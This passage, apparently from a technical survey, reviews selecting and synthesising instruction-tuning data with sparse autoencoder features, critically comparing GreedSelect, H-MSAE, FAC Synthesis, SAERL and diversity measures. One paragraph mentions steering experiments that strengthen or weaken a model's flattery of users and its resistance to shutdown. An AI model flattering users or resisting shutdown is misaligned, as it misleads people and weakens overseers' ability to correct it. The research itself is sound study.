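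They repeated the Alpaca experiment with two other base models, this time comparing their selectors with the longest instructions and the longest responses.

| Selector | Gemma-2-9B, 1,000 | Gemma-2-9B, 3,000 | Llama-2-7B, 1,000 | Llama-2-7B, 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest instructions | 32.25 | 36.69 | 31.41 | 36.21 |
| Longest responses | 35.61 | 37.05 | 33.57 | 35.49 |
| GreedSelect | 37.65 | 35.97 | 30.94 | 37.77 |
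| SimScale | 38.01 | 38.49 | 33.81 | 36.45 |

SimScale beat both length baselines in every column, but on Llama-2-7B its lead over the better one was only 0.24 points, or two instructions. GreedSelect had the best score in one column and fell below both length baselines in two others. On Gemma, its score fell as the budget grew, reaching 34.17 with 5,000 examples. That should not have happened if covering more features reliably produced better models.

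### AlpacaEval and knowledge tests

The largest advantage was on AlpacaEval 2.0. Model judges tend to prefer longer answers, so this version also reports a length-controlled win rate. Yang and colleagues tuned Llama-2-13B on 5,000 WizardLM examples chosen by each of four selectors, and compared the results with published scores for other models. Repr Filter is the embedding filter from DEITA.

| Model | Win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
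|---|---|---|
| GreedSelect | 19.61 | 22.81 |
| Longest responses | 5.86 | 7.04 |
| Repr Filter | 4.91 | 9.55 |
| InsTag | 3.42 | 6.08 |
| WizardLM 70B | 14.38 | 17.57 |

GreedSelect's win rate is more than three times that of the next-best selector and exceeds that of a WizardLM model with five times as many parameters. The choice of 5,000 examples alone seems unlikely to explain these results, since the same selector led by only a few points on IFEval and sometimes did worse than picking long texts. Differences in the prompt format or in how the models generated their answers could partly explain them. The comparison does not include SimScale.

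They also had GPT-4o compare pairs of answers directly, and volunteers with or studying for a PhD judged answers to 200 of the 805 test instructions. Their selectors again did better. Before the GPT-4o comparison, they cut both answers to the same length, which removes the judge's preference for length but penalises an answer that leaves its main point until the end.

The selectors hardly differed on knowledge tests. With 1,000 Alpaca examples, MMLU scores for all six selectors were between 53.2 and 54.5, and tuning on the full pool gave 53.3. Yang and colleagues take this to mean that tuning on a small subset leaves factual knowledge mostly intact, which seems right. These scores are therefore of little use for judging which subset is better.

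### A second SAE

Yang and colleagues ran GreedSelect on Alpaca with the original SAE and with one that Google had trained on Gemma 2 9B, a model from another family. If the method depended on one particular set of features, the results should differ.

| SAE used for selection | 1,000 examples | 3,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Their own, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 37.53 | 43.65 |
| Google's, on Gemma 2 9B | 35.25 | 43.88 |

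The two SAEs did about equally well. With the paper's own SAE design on the 29th layer of Llama instead of the 31st, the best scores were 1.3 to 2.3 points lower.

So a developer might not need a custom SAE, and the method would then take much less compute. But similar scores don't show that the two SAEs selected similar examples or measured the same kind of diversity. Both selections began with the longest instructions, which alone could have made the results similar.

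### Length and the number of features

Yang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between the length of a text and its number of active features. If the relationship is roughly linear, length accounts for about 85 percent of the variation in feature counts. This is expected because a text's feature set includes features from all its tokens, so each additional token gives more features a chance to pass the threshold.

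They use the correlation to explain why Zhao and colleagues got a surprisingly good model by training on only the longest responses. They argue that longer responses contain more features and are therefore more diverse.

The correlation is equally consistent with the opposite explanation, that long examples may be useful for other reasons, such as giving the model more tokens to learn from or teaching it to write more detailed answers. A selector that favours examples with many features would then do well because it picks long ones. Deciding between the two explanations requires comparing examples of equal length with different numbers of features, which Yang and colleagues did not do.

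Their explanation also extends a claim about single examples to a whole dataset. The number of features in one example corresponds to what Lu and colleagues call complexity. A thousand long texts can each have many features and still share most of them, so picking long texts does not guarantee a diverse set.

In later work, Cui and colleagues held the mix of lengths fixed, and their method based on SAE features still did slightly better than quality scores alone. This suggests that the features carry some information beyond length and quality, though not much.

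Swift and Psounis (2026), in *Follow the Features*, removed the advantage of long examples by fixing the sequence length at 256 tokens. They also objected that Yang and colleagues treat all active features as equal, whether strong or weak. Their own selector ranks feature $j$ by

$$\text{importance}_j = \frac{\mu_j \, \|w_j\|}{H_j},$$

where $\mu_j$ is its average activation over the dataset, $\|w_j\|$ the length of its decoder direction, and $H_j$ the entropy of its activations when active. Common, strong and steady features rank highest. The selector keeps the top four, adds one at random for diversity, and picks the 100 examples that express these five most strongly at their last token.

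This is nearly the opposite of covering rare features, and it worked about as well as two other recent selection methods. Qwen3-8B tuned on 100 Alpaca examples chosen this way won 13.7 percent of comparisons on AlpacaEval, compared with 12.0 percent for random examples and 15.6 percent for the best competing method. The test used 300 questions, so the lead over random selection is about five answers, averaged over three training runs. With Llama-3.1-8B and UltraChat, every win rate was below 1 percent.

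The same four features also ranked highest for both Alpaca and UltraChat. Perhaps they reflect how chat answers usually end, since the selector uses only the last token. Swift and Psounis did not include Yang and colleagues' selectors in their main comparison, so it is still unclear whether activation strength improves on simple presence.

### Better features or a better rule

An SAE-based selector changes both the representation and the selection rule, so a good result could come from either. *Mind the Tail* (2026) separates the two for image data. It applies the same selection rule, K-Center-Greedy (the farthest-point rule), once to embeddings from the image model DINO and once to SAE features.

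| Dataset and representation | 10% of data kept | 30% of data kept | 50% of data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| NABirds, DINO | 31.6 | 64.9 | 74.1 |
| NABirds, SAE | 32.7 | 66.5 | 75.0 |
| Waterbirds, DINO | 57.5 | 64.2 | 79.4 |
| Waterbirds, SAE | 61.2 | 70.3 | 77.0 |

The NABirds rows give accuracy at recognising bird species, and the Waterbirds rows give it for the group of images where the model does worst. SAE features raised accuracy in five of the six cases, by 0.9 to 6.1 points.

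But on NABirds with 10 percent of the data, K-Center-Greedy with SAE features still did worse than random selection, which reached 35.6 percent. Replacing K-Center-Greedy with the selection rule that *Mind the Tail* proposes added another 10.2 points, compared with 1.1 points from switching to SAE features. NABirds is an image dataset, and the relative gains may differ for text, but the result is a reason not to credit the SAE with everything an SAE-based selector achieves.

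### Dependence on the random seed

An SAE's weights start as random numbers set by a seed. If SAEs found the real concepts in a model, two SAEs trained from different seeds should learn the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by matching the features of two such SAEs one to one. They did the matching once with encoder weights and once with decoder weights, and counted a pair of features as shared if both matchings paired them with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

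Two SAEs with about 131,000 features each, trained with different seeds on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 percent of their features. A smaller pair on Pythia-160M shared 42 percent. Even with nine seeds on Pythia, about 35 percent of the features in any one SAE had no counterpart in the other eight.

Some of the missing features were meaningful. One that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases had a good description in one SAE but no match in another. So one SAE may miss a kind of content that another would count.

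Overlap fell as the number of features grew and was lower in the last layer than in the middle ones. It was also lower for TopK SAEs than for ReLU SAEs. Yang and colleagues use a TopK SAE with 131,072 features at the last layer, so its features may be among the less reproducible ones, although the layer comparison comes from a much smaller model.

A low reconstruction loss does not show that an SAE has learned the same features as one trained on more data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs for Gemma-2-2B on smaller amounts of data and compared them with one trained on 500 million tokens. After 50 million tokens, the reconstructions were nearly as good, but by the same strict criterion only 29 percent of the features matched for a variant of TopK, up from 2 percent after 5 million tokens. For a ReLU SAE, 47 percent matched.

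### Replies to the seed problem

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that careful design can make features consistent across runs. They matched features between runs on Pythia-160M and averaged the cosine similarity over all matched pairs. Their TopK SAEs reached about 0.80, among the best of the seven designs they tested.

That ranking seems to contradict Paulo and Belrose, who found ReLU SAEs more stable than TopK ones, but the studies used different methods. Song and colleagues tuned each design's settings for consistency and averaged similarities instead of counting the pairs above a threshold. Many features in their ReLU SAEs were also hardly ever active, which lowered the average.

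The other reply is that the unstable features have little effect. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with different seeds. About 52 percent of the features reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and 10 percent reappeared in at most 5 percent. Removing unstable features hardly affected the reconstruction or GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones.

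Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different runs span much the same region of the space. The SAEs seem to differ mainly in how they divide that region into features. In a simulation where the true features were known, SAEs recovered such a region but not the individual features in it.

This is partly reassuring for a diversity measure. If two SAEs divide the same region differently, a dataset that spreads across the region should activate many features in both, so the total number of active features may be fairly stable even though individual features are not. But two examples that share a feature in one SAE may not share one in the other, and the selectors use shared features to choose examples.

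The first few examples GreedSelect picks already cover the common features, so its later decisions depend on rarer ones, which tend to be the least reproducible. Song and colleagues found an average similarity between runs of 0.96 for the most frequent features but 0.51 for the rarest. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment, unstable features were active less than half as often as stable ones and responded more to surface details such as punctuation and word fragments. Late in the selection, GreedSelect may therefore accept an example because it contains an unusual string of characters. The threshold of 10 might filter out some unstable features, since very strong activations were more common among the stable ones.

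More training reduces the share of unstable features only up to a point. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, the share levelled off at about 8 percent after 10 billion tokens. Other SAE designs have fewer unstable features, but sometimes explain less of the variance in the model's vectors. Only 0.3 percent of the features in a ReLU SAE were unstable, but it explained 83 percent of the variance in GPT-2's vectors, compared with 89 percent for the TopK version.

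A language model could still write convincing descriptions of features from SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing, but few of those features reappeared with another seed. A plausible description is therefore weak evidence that a feature corresponds to anything the model under study has learned.

### Width and feature splitting

Researchers also choose the number of features, which changes what counts as the same content. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) discusses feature splitting, where one feature of a small SAE becomes several more specific ones in a larger SAE. In one example, a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, split into three features for letters, digits and encoded text characters.

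Stirling's point about categories also applies to SAE features. A small SAE might have one feature for sorting a list in any programming language, while a larger one has separate features for Python and Java. The two sorts in the toy pool would share a feature in the small SAE, so GreedSelect might reject the second, but it would accept both with the larger SAE. A feature count is therefore meaningful only for comparing datasets measured with the same SAE.

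Training smaller SAEs doesn't make their features basic units. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* trains a second SAE on the decoder directions of an original SAE and finds that many of the original's features are combinations of simpler ones.

Specific features can also keep general ones from activating. Paulo and Belrose describe an example from earlier research, in which a feature for words that start with L did not activate on "lion" because a feature for that word was active instead. Two texts can then share a property without sharing the feature for it, and a selector will overestimate how different they are.

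### Redundant features and training text

Redundant features have a similar effect. Pan, Wang and Lei report in *Beyond Sparsity* that SAEs often learn many similar features. If three features represent an example's one property, the example counts as three times as varied as it should. InsTag similarly overcounted mathematics questions before it merged tags that occurred together. Yang and colleagues' selectors have no comparable merging step.

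Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined hundreds of SAEs and found that the dominant features, which account for the largest share of the total activation, were more redundant and harder to interpret than the others. This may not matter much for GreedSelect if the dominant features occur in most texts, because the first few examples would cover them. It matters more for any measure that compares how many features two examples share, since common features with little meaning would make most pairs look alike.

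The text used to train the SAE can also cause problems. Yang and colleagues joined texts and cut them into blocks, as is usual in pretraining. *Breaking the Block* argues that this harms SAEs for chat models because the model's vectors mix in context from unrelated texts in the same block. It reports better reconstruction and more interpretable features when the SAE processes one example at a time.

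## Feature hierarchies and synthetic data for missing features

Yang and colleagues' selectors treat SAE features as a flat list, so a feature for Java counts as much as one for programming in general. They also ignore the quality of examples. Three methods from 2026 go further. H-MSAE arranges features in levels and weights examples by quality. FAC Synthesis finds features that a dataset lacks and generates examples that contain them. SAERL uses features to filter, order and group problems for reinforcement learning.

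### H-MSAE: nested features

Cui and colleagues use Qwen3-8B to compute one vector for each conversation, whereas Yang and colleagues used one for each token. They then train a Matryoshka SAE on these vectors. It is trained to reconstruct each vector roughly from the first 1,024 features, better from the first 4,096, and best from all 16,384. An ordinary SAE is trained only to reconstruct the vector from all its features together.

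If $e_i$ is the vector for conversation $i$ and $z_i^{(1:D_\ell)}$ holds its first $D_\ell$ activations, the training loss is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{\ell=1}^{3}\alpha_\ell\,\big\|e_i - W_{\text{dec}}^{(\ell)} z_i^{(1:D_\ell)}\big\|^2,$$

where $\alpha_\ell$ is the weight on each of the three reconstructions. This pushes broad, common properties into the first 1,024 features and leaves finer distinctions to the later ones. It should also reduce the problem with "lion", where a specific feature kept a general one from activating, because the general features have to work without the specific ones.

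Each conversation keeps at most 64 active features, however long it is, whereas a long text could collect hundreds in Yang and colleagues' method.

### Finding parents

The features now fall into three levels: 1,024 coarse ones, 3,072 middle ones and 12,288 fine ones. To link the levels, Cui and colleagues check where features are active. If $S_f$ is the set of conversations that activate feature $f$, the containment of $f$ in a coarser feature $p$ is

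$$\text{cont}(f,p) = \frac{|S_f \cap S_p|}{|S_f|}.$$

Suppose one feature is active on both sorting exercises in the toy pool and another only on the Java sort. The containment of the Java feature in the sorting feature is 1, but the reverse containment is 0.5, so the measure shows which feature is more general.

Each feature keeps up to four parents from the next coarser level, with weights proportional to $\exp(\text{cont}(f,p)/0.1)$, which strongly favours the best match. If a feature has two candidate parents with containments of 0.9 and 0.6, the first gets 95 percent of the weight.

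The formula doesn't correct for how common a parent is. A coarse feature that is active on every conversation contains all other features perfectly, so it would rank as a top parent for all of them without being related to any.

When an example activates a fine feature, it also contributes to the feature's ancestors:

$$\tilde z_{iu} = z_{iu} + \sum_{f \in \text{Desc}(u)} \pi_{f \to u}\, z_{if}.$$

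Here $\text{Desc}(u)$ is the set of features below $u$, and $\pi_{f\to u}$ combines the parent weights along the path from $f$ to $u$ with a decay factor of 0.5 for depth.

### Quality weights and length quotas

The score of a subset $S$ has the same general form as in MIG and TAGS:

$$F(S) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{3}\lambda_\ell \sum_{f \in \mathcal{F}_\ell} \varphi\Big(\sum_{i \in S}\omega_i\,\tilde z_{if}\Big), \qquad \omega_i = \Big(\frac{q_i}{\bar q}\Big)^{0.5}.$$

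Here $\mathcal{F}_\ell$ is the set of features at level $\ell$, $\lambda_\ell$ is that level's weight, and $\varphi$ is close to $z^{0.85}$, the function in TAGS. The weight $\omega_i$ depends on how an example's quality score $q_i$ compares with the pool's average. An example with half the average quality score counts 0.71 times as much as an average one, whereas in MIG it would count half as much.

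The quality scores come from DEITA's scorer, which tends to give short examples higher scores. To counteract this, Cui and colleagues sort the pool by length into 40 equal-sized bins and select a number of conversations from each bin in proportion to their average length.

To save time, the search evaluates only 43 random candidates per step, all from bins that still have room, and selects the one with the largest gain. This shortcut has its own guarantee when the budget is the only constraint, but Cui and colleagues don't claim that the guarantee holds with length quotas.

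### Which parts help

The table compares H-MSAE with MIG on 50,000 examples from Tulu 3. Each figure is H-MSAE's lead in points, averaged over three training runs.

| Base model | Tests with checkable answers | Tests with a model judge | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +0.88 | +1.22 | +1.05 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.95 | +2.17 | +1.56 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.19 | +1.43 | +0.62 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.30 | +1.46 | +0.87 |

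Most of the overall leads are much larger than the variation between runs, but Mistral's lead is about the same size as the variation in its results. The lead is larger on the judged tests for every model, and on Qwen3-8B it comes entirely from those tests.

Part of H-MSAE's advantage over MIG comes from longer examples. When Cui and colleagues gave MIG's training set the same number of response tokens as H-MSAE's, the lead on Qwen3-4B fell from 1.56 to 1.07 points.

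They also removed one component at a time and retrained Qwen3-1.7B with a fixed number of training steps.

| Version | Average |
|---|---|
| Full H-MSAE | 46.79 |
| Without the coarse and middle reconstruction losses | 46.29 |
| Without contributions to ancestors | 45.92 |
| Without length quotas | 45.70 |
| Without quality weights | 45.35 |
| Without quality weights or length quotas | 45.07 |

Quality weighting matters most, as it did in TAGS. The Matryoshka training itself changes the result by only 0.50 points, which could be noise, since H-MSAE's average on this model had a standard deviation of 0.37 between runs.

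The length quotas seem to help by controlling the mix of lengths. Weighting long conversations more heavily did not consistently raise the overall average, although it affected scores on the judged tests more.

The ablation probably overstates the importance of ancestors. In a separate test with three runs per version, Qwen3-4B scored 57.54 when the selector used only the fine features, 58.71 with all three levels but no links between them, and 58.86 with the full method. With random parents it scored 58.48. Most of the benefit came from counting features at several levels of detail, and very little came from the links between levels.

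H-MSAE also beat Yang and colleagues' selectors, GreedSelect and SimScale, by 2.3 to 3.1 points on the two smaller Qwen3 models. That comparison can't show whether H-MSAE's features are better, because it also uses quality scores and the other two don't.

*Hierarchical Data Selection via Manifold Coverage and Sparse Feature Coverage* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in data that combines images and text. Its selector first clusters the examples, then picks from each cluster by quality and SAE features. With a tenth of the data, random selection reached 95.3 percent of the performance of full training, clusters alone 97.7 percent, SAE features alone 101.4 percent and both together 102.1 percent. The clusters-only version picked randomly within each cluster, so the SAE version's advantage presumably includes the effect of quality scores.

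### Running time

Cui and colleagues timed the full selection process on one GPU. H-MSAE took 7 hours 22 minutes and MIG 36 hours 34 minutes.

| Step | H-MSAE | MIG |
|---|---|---|
| Tagging | none | 28 h 28 min |
| Embedding | 3 h 13 min | none |
| Quality and complexity scores | 4 h 2 min (quality only) | 7 h 40 min |
| Training and applying the SAE | 5 min | none |
| Building the hierarchy or graph | 8 s | 37 s |
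| Selecting examples | 29 s | 22 min |

Tagging accounts for almost all of the difference, because a language model has to write tags for every example. The SAE needs little compute because it works on one vector per conversation. Without quality scores, H-MSAE took about 3 hours 20 minutes and scored 60.54 on Qwen3-8B, almost the same as MIG's 60.63.

### The quality–diversity theorem

Cui and colleagues motivate the method with a theorem. They model training as one small step of size $\eta$ along the average gradient of a subset $S$ with $B$ examples, and calculate how much this step should lower the loss on some target distribution:

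$$\mathbb{E}[U(S)] \approx C_B + w_Q\,Q(S) + w_D\,D(S), \qquad w_Q = \frac{\eta^2\nu}{2B}, \quad w_D = \frac{\eta^2\chi}{2}\Big(1 - \frac{1}{B}\Big).$$

$Q(S)$ is the average quality of the examples, $D(S)$ is their diversity, and $w_Q$ and $w_D$ are their weights. The constant $\nu$ measures the noise in the gradients, $\chi$ measures how sharply the target loss curves along an example's gradient, and $C_B$ doesn't depend on which examples are in the subset.

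The idea is that curvature makes a step overshoot. Gradients that all point the same way add up to a long step, which overshoots the most, so varied gradients are better. Noise adds to the overshoot, and the theorem defines high-quality examples as those with less noise.

$D(S)$ is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the examples' expected gradients, after a rescaling that accounts for curvature. It is therefore an average pairwise distance, the kind of measure that Su and colleagues advise against for embeddings. H-MSAE maximises coverage instead.

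The theorem assumes that every example's expected gradient is equally well aligned with the target and has the same curvature $\chi$. It also assumes that quality affects only the amount of noise, and that noise is uncorrelated across examples. The alignment assumption is strong because it excludes the most obvious difference between examples, which is whether they teach what the target requires. An example with a wrong answer, for instance, might push the model in the wrong direction.

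Cui and colleagues state that the theorem gives no direct guarantee for H-MSAE, because they have not shown that DEITA's scores and SAE coverage approximate $Q$ and $D$.

The theorem also fits their experiments poorly. Quality was the most valuable component in the ablation, but the theorem implies that with 50,000 examples it should matter very little, unless the noise is enormous or all candidate subsets are about equally diverse. This is because averaging over many examples cancels out noise, so the weight on quality shrinks in proportion to $1/B$, while the weight on diversity hardly changes.

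### Feature Activation Coverage

A selector can't add what the pool doesn't contain. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, use SAE features to find such gaps and fill them with generated examples. (They are not the Li and colleagues who selected data by answer divergence.)

Their measure, Feature Activation Coverage (FAC), compares a dataset with an anchor set, a larger collection that represents the target task. If $F_{\text{anchor}}$ and $F_{\text{data}}$ are the task-relevant features that are active at least once in each, then

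$$\text{FAC} = \frac{|F_{\text{data}}|}{|F_{\text{anchor}}|}, \qquad F_{\text{miss}} = F_{\text{anchor}} \setminus F_{\text{data}}.$$

Suppose the whole toy pool is the anchor set and activates ten features, one per category. A dataset with the Python sort, the poem and the quadratic for a child activates seven of them, so its FAC is 70 percent. The missing features are *Java*, *summarising* and *news*.

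FAC is tag coverage with SAE features in place of tags, except that it counts only relevant features. This restriction makes a big difference because it means FAC measures coverage of one task rather than diversity in general.

Li and colleagues trained an SAE with 65,536 features on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each feature, they collected the ten text spans that activate it most strongly. GPT-4o-mini summarised the spans and judged whether the feature was relevant to the task. When the task was detecting toxic requests, it accepted a feature that responds to questions about whom to rob and rejected one that responds to the word "According".

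Two annotators checked samples of the accepted features for three tasks, and both confirmed 84 to 86 percent as relevant. They didn't check the rejected features, so it is unclear how many relevant ones GPT-4o-mini missed.

### Writing examples for missing features

FAC Synthesis turns each missing feature into new training examples in two steps:

1. A generator, by default Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, receives a description of the feature and writes several candidates. The SAE measures how strongly each candidate activates the feature, and the method keeps the strongest and the weakest.
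2. The generator sees this pair as a good and a bad demonstration and writes more candidates. The method keeps those that activate the feature most strongly and discards any below a threshold.

For toxicity detection, the original data lacked 214 features. The two-step method produced examples that activated 82 percent of them, compared with 70 percent when the generator received only the description.

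Li and colleagues compared FAC Synthesis with other ways of generating the same number of examples.

| Task | Synthetic examples | Baseline | Best other generator | FAC Synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity detection | 200 | 39.0 | 58.8 | 62.6 |
| Reward modelling | 300 | 62.9 | 72.8 | 76.2 |
| Steering, sycophancy | 3 | 16.7 | 21.3 | 40.7 |
| Steering, survival instinct | 3 | −2.0 | 23.3 | 40.0 |
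| Instruction following | 2,000 | 1.8 | 11.3 | 20.3 |

The toxicity score is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 100 for a perfect detector and about 7 for random guessing on this test. FAC Synthesis had the best average, but its lead of 3.8 points is no larger than the variation between runs.

A reward model predicts which of two answers people prefer, and its score is the percentage of predictions it gets right. FAC Synthesis had the best average score, but on reasoning questions it scored 62.6 percent while a competitor scored 75.8 percent.

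In steering, researchers add a vector to a model's internal state to strengthen or weaken a behaviour, here flattering the user or resisting shutdown. The score is how much the model's choices change between adding and subtracting the vector. With only three examples per behaviour, some methods' scores varied by more than 20 points between runs, so these large gains are weak evidence.

The instruction-following score is the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0. FAC Synthesis nearly doubled the best competitor's score and did about as well as Magpie, another synthetic dataset, did with 300,000 examples. But the prompt GPT-4o-mini used to judge relevance included a line about AlpacaEval 2.0 favouring direct answers. The choice of features therefore drew on knowledge of the test, which may have inflated the result a little.

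Prismatic Synthesis, Jung and colleagues' method for filling gaps between gradients, did much worse on this test (7.7), but they designed it for reasoning, where FAC Synthesis helps least. FAC Synthesis raised accuracy on the school mathematics test GSM8K by 0.3 to 1.5 points and scores on a programming test by 0 to 1.5 points. Li and colleagues suspect that features from a single layer can't represent reasoning that involves many layers.

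### Why the generated examples help

In Li and colleagues' toxicity detection experiments, targeting sparsely filled clusters of embeddings gave a score of 45.6, targeting random SAE features gave 50.6, and targeting missing, relevant SAE features gave 62.6. Choosing the right features therefore mattered more than switching from embeddings to an SAE.

The number of different features also mattered, independently of the number of examples. With the total fixed at 200 examples, the score rose as the examples covered a larger share of the missing features.

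Weighting features by how strongly they activate raised the score only from 62.6 to 63.0, and weighting them by frequency lowered it to 61.7. Swift and Psounis objected that recording only whether features are present loses information, but here the loss was small.

The method also tolerates mistakes in the descriptions. Replacing a fifth of them with descriptions of random features lowered the score to 58.9, about the same as the best competing method's.

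Li and colleagues support the method with an upper bound on a model's error. One part of the bound grows with the distance between the generated data and the target task, and covering missing features is meant to reduce that distance. The other part grows with the entropy of the generated dataset, so less varied data would reduce it. They use this second part to justify the pairs of demonstrations, which make the generator's output more predictable.

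### Do different models share features?

Li and colleagues also tested whether features from one model can help another. They used Llama to find the missing features and write the examples, then trained three models on the data. Toxicity detection scores rose from 39.0 to 49.1 for Llama, from 27.7 to 47.2 for Mistral and from 51.4 to 68.2 for Qwen2. Although Llama was the weaker detector, its features improved Qwen2's score by 1.6 to 5.1 points more than Qwen2's own features did.

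They conclude that the model families share an interpretable feature space. The evidence does not establish this, because only text passes from one model to another. Well-chosen toxic requests would probably help any detector, even if no two models represented toxicity in the same way. The experiment does show that a list of gaps found with one model can be useful for another. To show that the features themselves are shared, researchers would have to match them directly. Paulo and Belrose did this for SAEs trained on the same model and found that most features had no match.

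### SAERL: organising data for reinforcement learning

Many developers follow instruction tuning with reinforcement learning. The model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Jing, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Teach the Way It Thinks*, use SAE features to decide which mathematics problems to train on, in what order, and which to put in the same batch (the group of problems used for one update of the model).

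To filter the problems, the SAERL method computes gradients from a small model's attempts and expresses them in terms of SAE features. It then applies DEITA's filter to these gradients instead of embeddings, going through the problems from the strongest gradient to the weakest and keeping one only if its gradient is not too similar to that of any problem already kept.

The training algorithm, GRPO, learns only from differences between attempts at the same problem, so problems that the small model always solves or always fails produce no gradient. SAERL drops the problems the model always solves but keeps those it always fails, since a better model may learn from them later. This leaves 43 percent of the 103,000 problems.

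SAERL groups the remaining problems into ten clusters by their SAE activations. It sorts the problems in each cluster from easy to hard, using a difficulty predictor trained on 3,000 labelled problems. It then cuts each cluster into batches of 128 and alternates between clusters.

### Diversity within a batch

At this point each batch contains only similar problems. To add some variety, SAERL swaps the last few problems in each batch with those of a batch from another cluster that has similar difficulty and length. Jing and colleagues tried swapping 0, 4, 8, 16 and 32 problems. Performance peaked at 8 and declined as further swaps made the batches more diverse. Maximizing diversity across the whole dataset is a separate goal from maximizing it within each batch, and here maximizing batch diversity hurt performance.

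Jing and colleagues explain this with a trade-off. A batch from one cluster gives a consistent gradient, but one that may differ from the best direction for the data as a whole. If a share $\rho$ of the batch comes from another cluster, the squared error of the gradient changes by

$$\Delta(\rho) = -2\rho\,\langle r, v\rangle + \rho^2\|v\|^2 + \frac{\rho}{b}\,\text{tr}(\Sigma_d - \Sigma_c).$$

Here $r$ and $v$ both start at the first cluster's average gradient, with $r$ pointing to the ideal gradient and $v$ to the second cluster's average. The batch size is $b$, and the last term is the change in noise. If $v$ points roughly the same way as $r$, a little mixing helps, but too much overshoots the ideal gradient.

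This analysis shows that an optimum can exist, but not why it should be as low as 8 problems in 128. If the two clusters are equally noisy and equally far from the ideal gradient, the formula is lowest at $\rho = 0.5$, or 64 problems exchanged. Perhaps larger exchanges hurt for another reason, such as disturbing the order of difficulty. Jing and colleagues call the analysis a heuristic.

### SAERL's ablation

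Jing and colleagues tested each component on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with six mathematics benchmarks. One of these, AIME24, has only 30 problems, so a single problem changes the overall average by more than half a point. The table therefore also gives the average of the other five. The last column shows how many training steps each version needed to reach a common target, averaged over the six benchmarks.

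| Version | All six | Without AIME24 | Steps to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 49.5 | 53.4 | 600 |
| Batching only | 49.8 | 53.1 | 590 |
| Ordering only | 50.9 | 53.7 | 610 |
| Filtering only | 52.4 | 55.5 | 427 |
| Ordering and batching | 52.5 | 55.0 | 437 |
| All three | 52.6 | 55.8 | 333 |

Filtering alone provides nearly all the improvement in accuracy. Ordering and batching do little separately but help when combined, and adding them to filtering mainly speeds up training. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the full method raised the average from 60.0 to 61.9, and the best competing method reached 61.4.

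SAE features scored higher than the model's ordinary internal vectors, both for filtering (52.4 against 50.8) and for ordering and batching (52.5 against 50.3). The choice of SAE also mattered. With features from Llama-3.1-8B instead of Qwen3-1.7B, the score for ordering and batching fell to 50.4, less than a point above ordinary GRPO.

Filtering took 33 GPU hours, about half as many as the faster of two competing gradient methods. Training the SAE it relies on took another 352 GPU hours, on a faster type of GPU. Public SAEs for Qwen models have since appeared, so other developers may be able to skip this training.

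## Do diversity scores predict model performance?

Wu considers diversity in the training data key to how well a model generalises. But a diversity score is useful to a developer only if datasets that score higher also tend to produce better models. Researchers can test this by building many datasets, training the same base model on each, and checking whether higher scores go with better performance.

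Yang and colleagues at Fudan University tested 11 existing measures in this way and then designed NovelSum to improve on them. They report a correlation of 0.97 between NovelSum and the performance of Llama-3-8B. Much of this high correlation comes from the choice of datasets.

### Eleven measures, 53 datasets

Each of the 53 datasets has 10,000 examples. Some come from the distance-based selectors described earlier, applied to one pool of ShareGPT, UltraChat and WizardLM. Others are random samples, either from this pool or from a single source such as Dolly, a set of instructions and answers written by a company's employees, or Alpaca. The rest are deliberately repetitive, with between 1 and 5,000 distinct examples, each copied until the total reaches 10,000.

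Yang and colleagues tuned Llama-3-8B on these datasets and Qwen-2.5-7B on a smaller collection of 25. They standardised each model's MT-Bench and AlpacaEval scores and added them to get one performance figure. For each diversity measure, they averaged two correlations with performance: Pearson's, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and Spearman's, which compares only the rankings.

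| Measure | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | −0.27 | −0.30 |
| vocd-D | −0.30 | −0.31 |
| Facility location | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Cluster entropy | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Log-determinant | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Average distance | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Vendi score | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Cluster inertia | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| NovelSum | 0.97 | 0.90 |

The first two measures are lexical. The type-token ratio is the share of distinct tokens in a short sample from each example, averaged over the dataset, and vocd-D is a refinement that depends less on sample length. Yang and colleagues think these measures fail because almost all instruction data uses a wide vocabulary. A more basic problem is that both are calculated within each example and never compare examples. The datasets that repeat one example 10,000 times have the highest type-token ratio, 0.887,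 compared with 0.870 for random samples from the pool.

The subsets chosen by K-Center-Greedy and by the naive rule of picking the most distant examples produced good models but scored low on facility location and cluster entropy, which compare a subset with the pool. This helps explain why facility location predicted performance much worse on Qwen, where the K-Center-Greedy subset had the lowest facility location score of any dataset but produced one of the best models.

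Distance-based measures have the opposite bias. They overrate K-Center-Greedy and DEITA's filter, which pick widely spaced examples, and underrate greedy facility location and equal sampling from clusters, which take more from the dense parts of the pool. The measures also handle duplicates badly, as the duplicated set in the earlier comparison showed.

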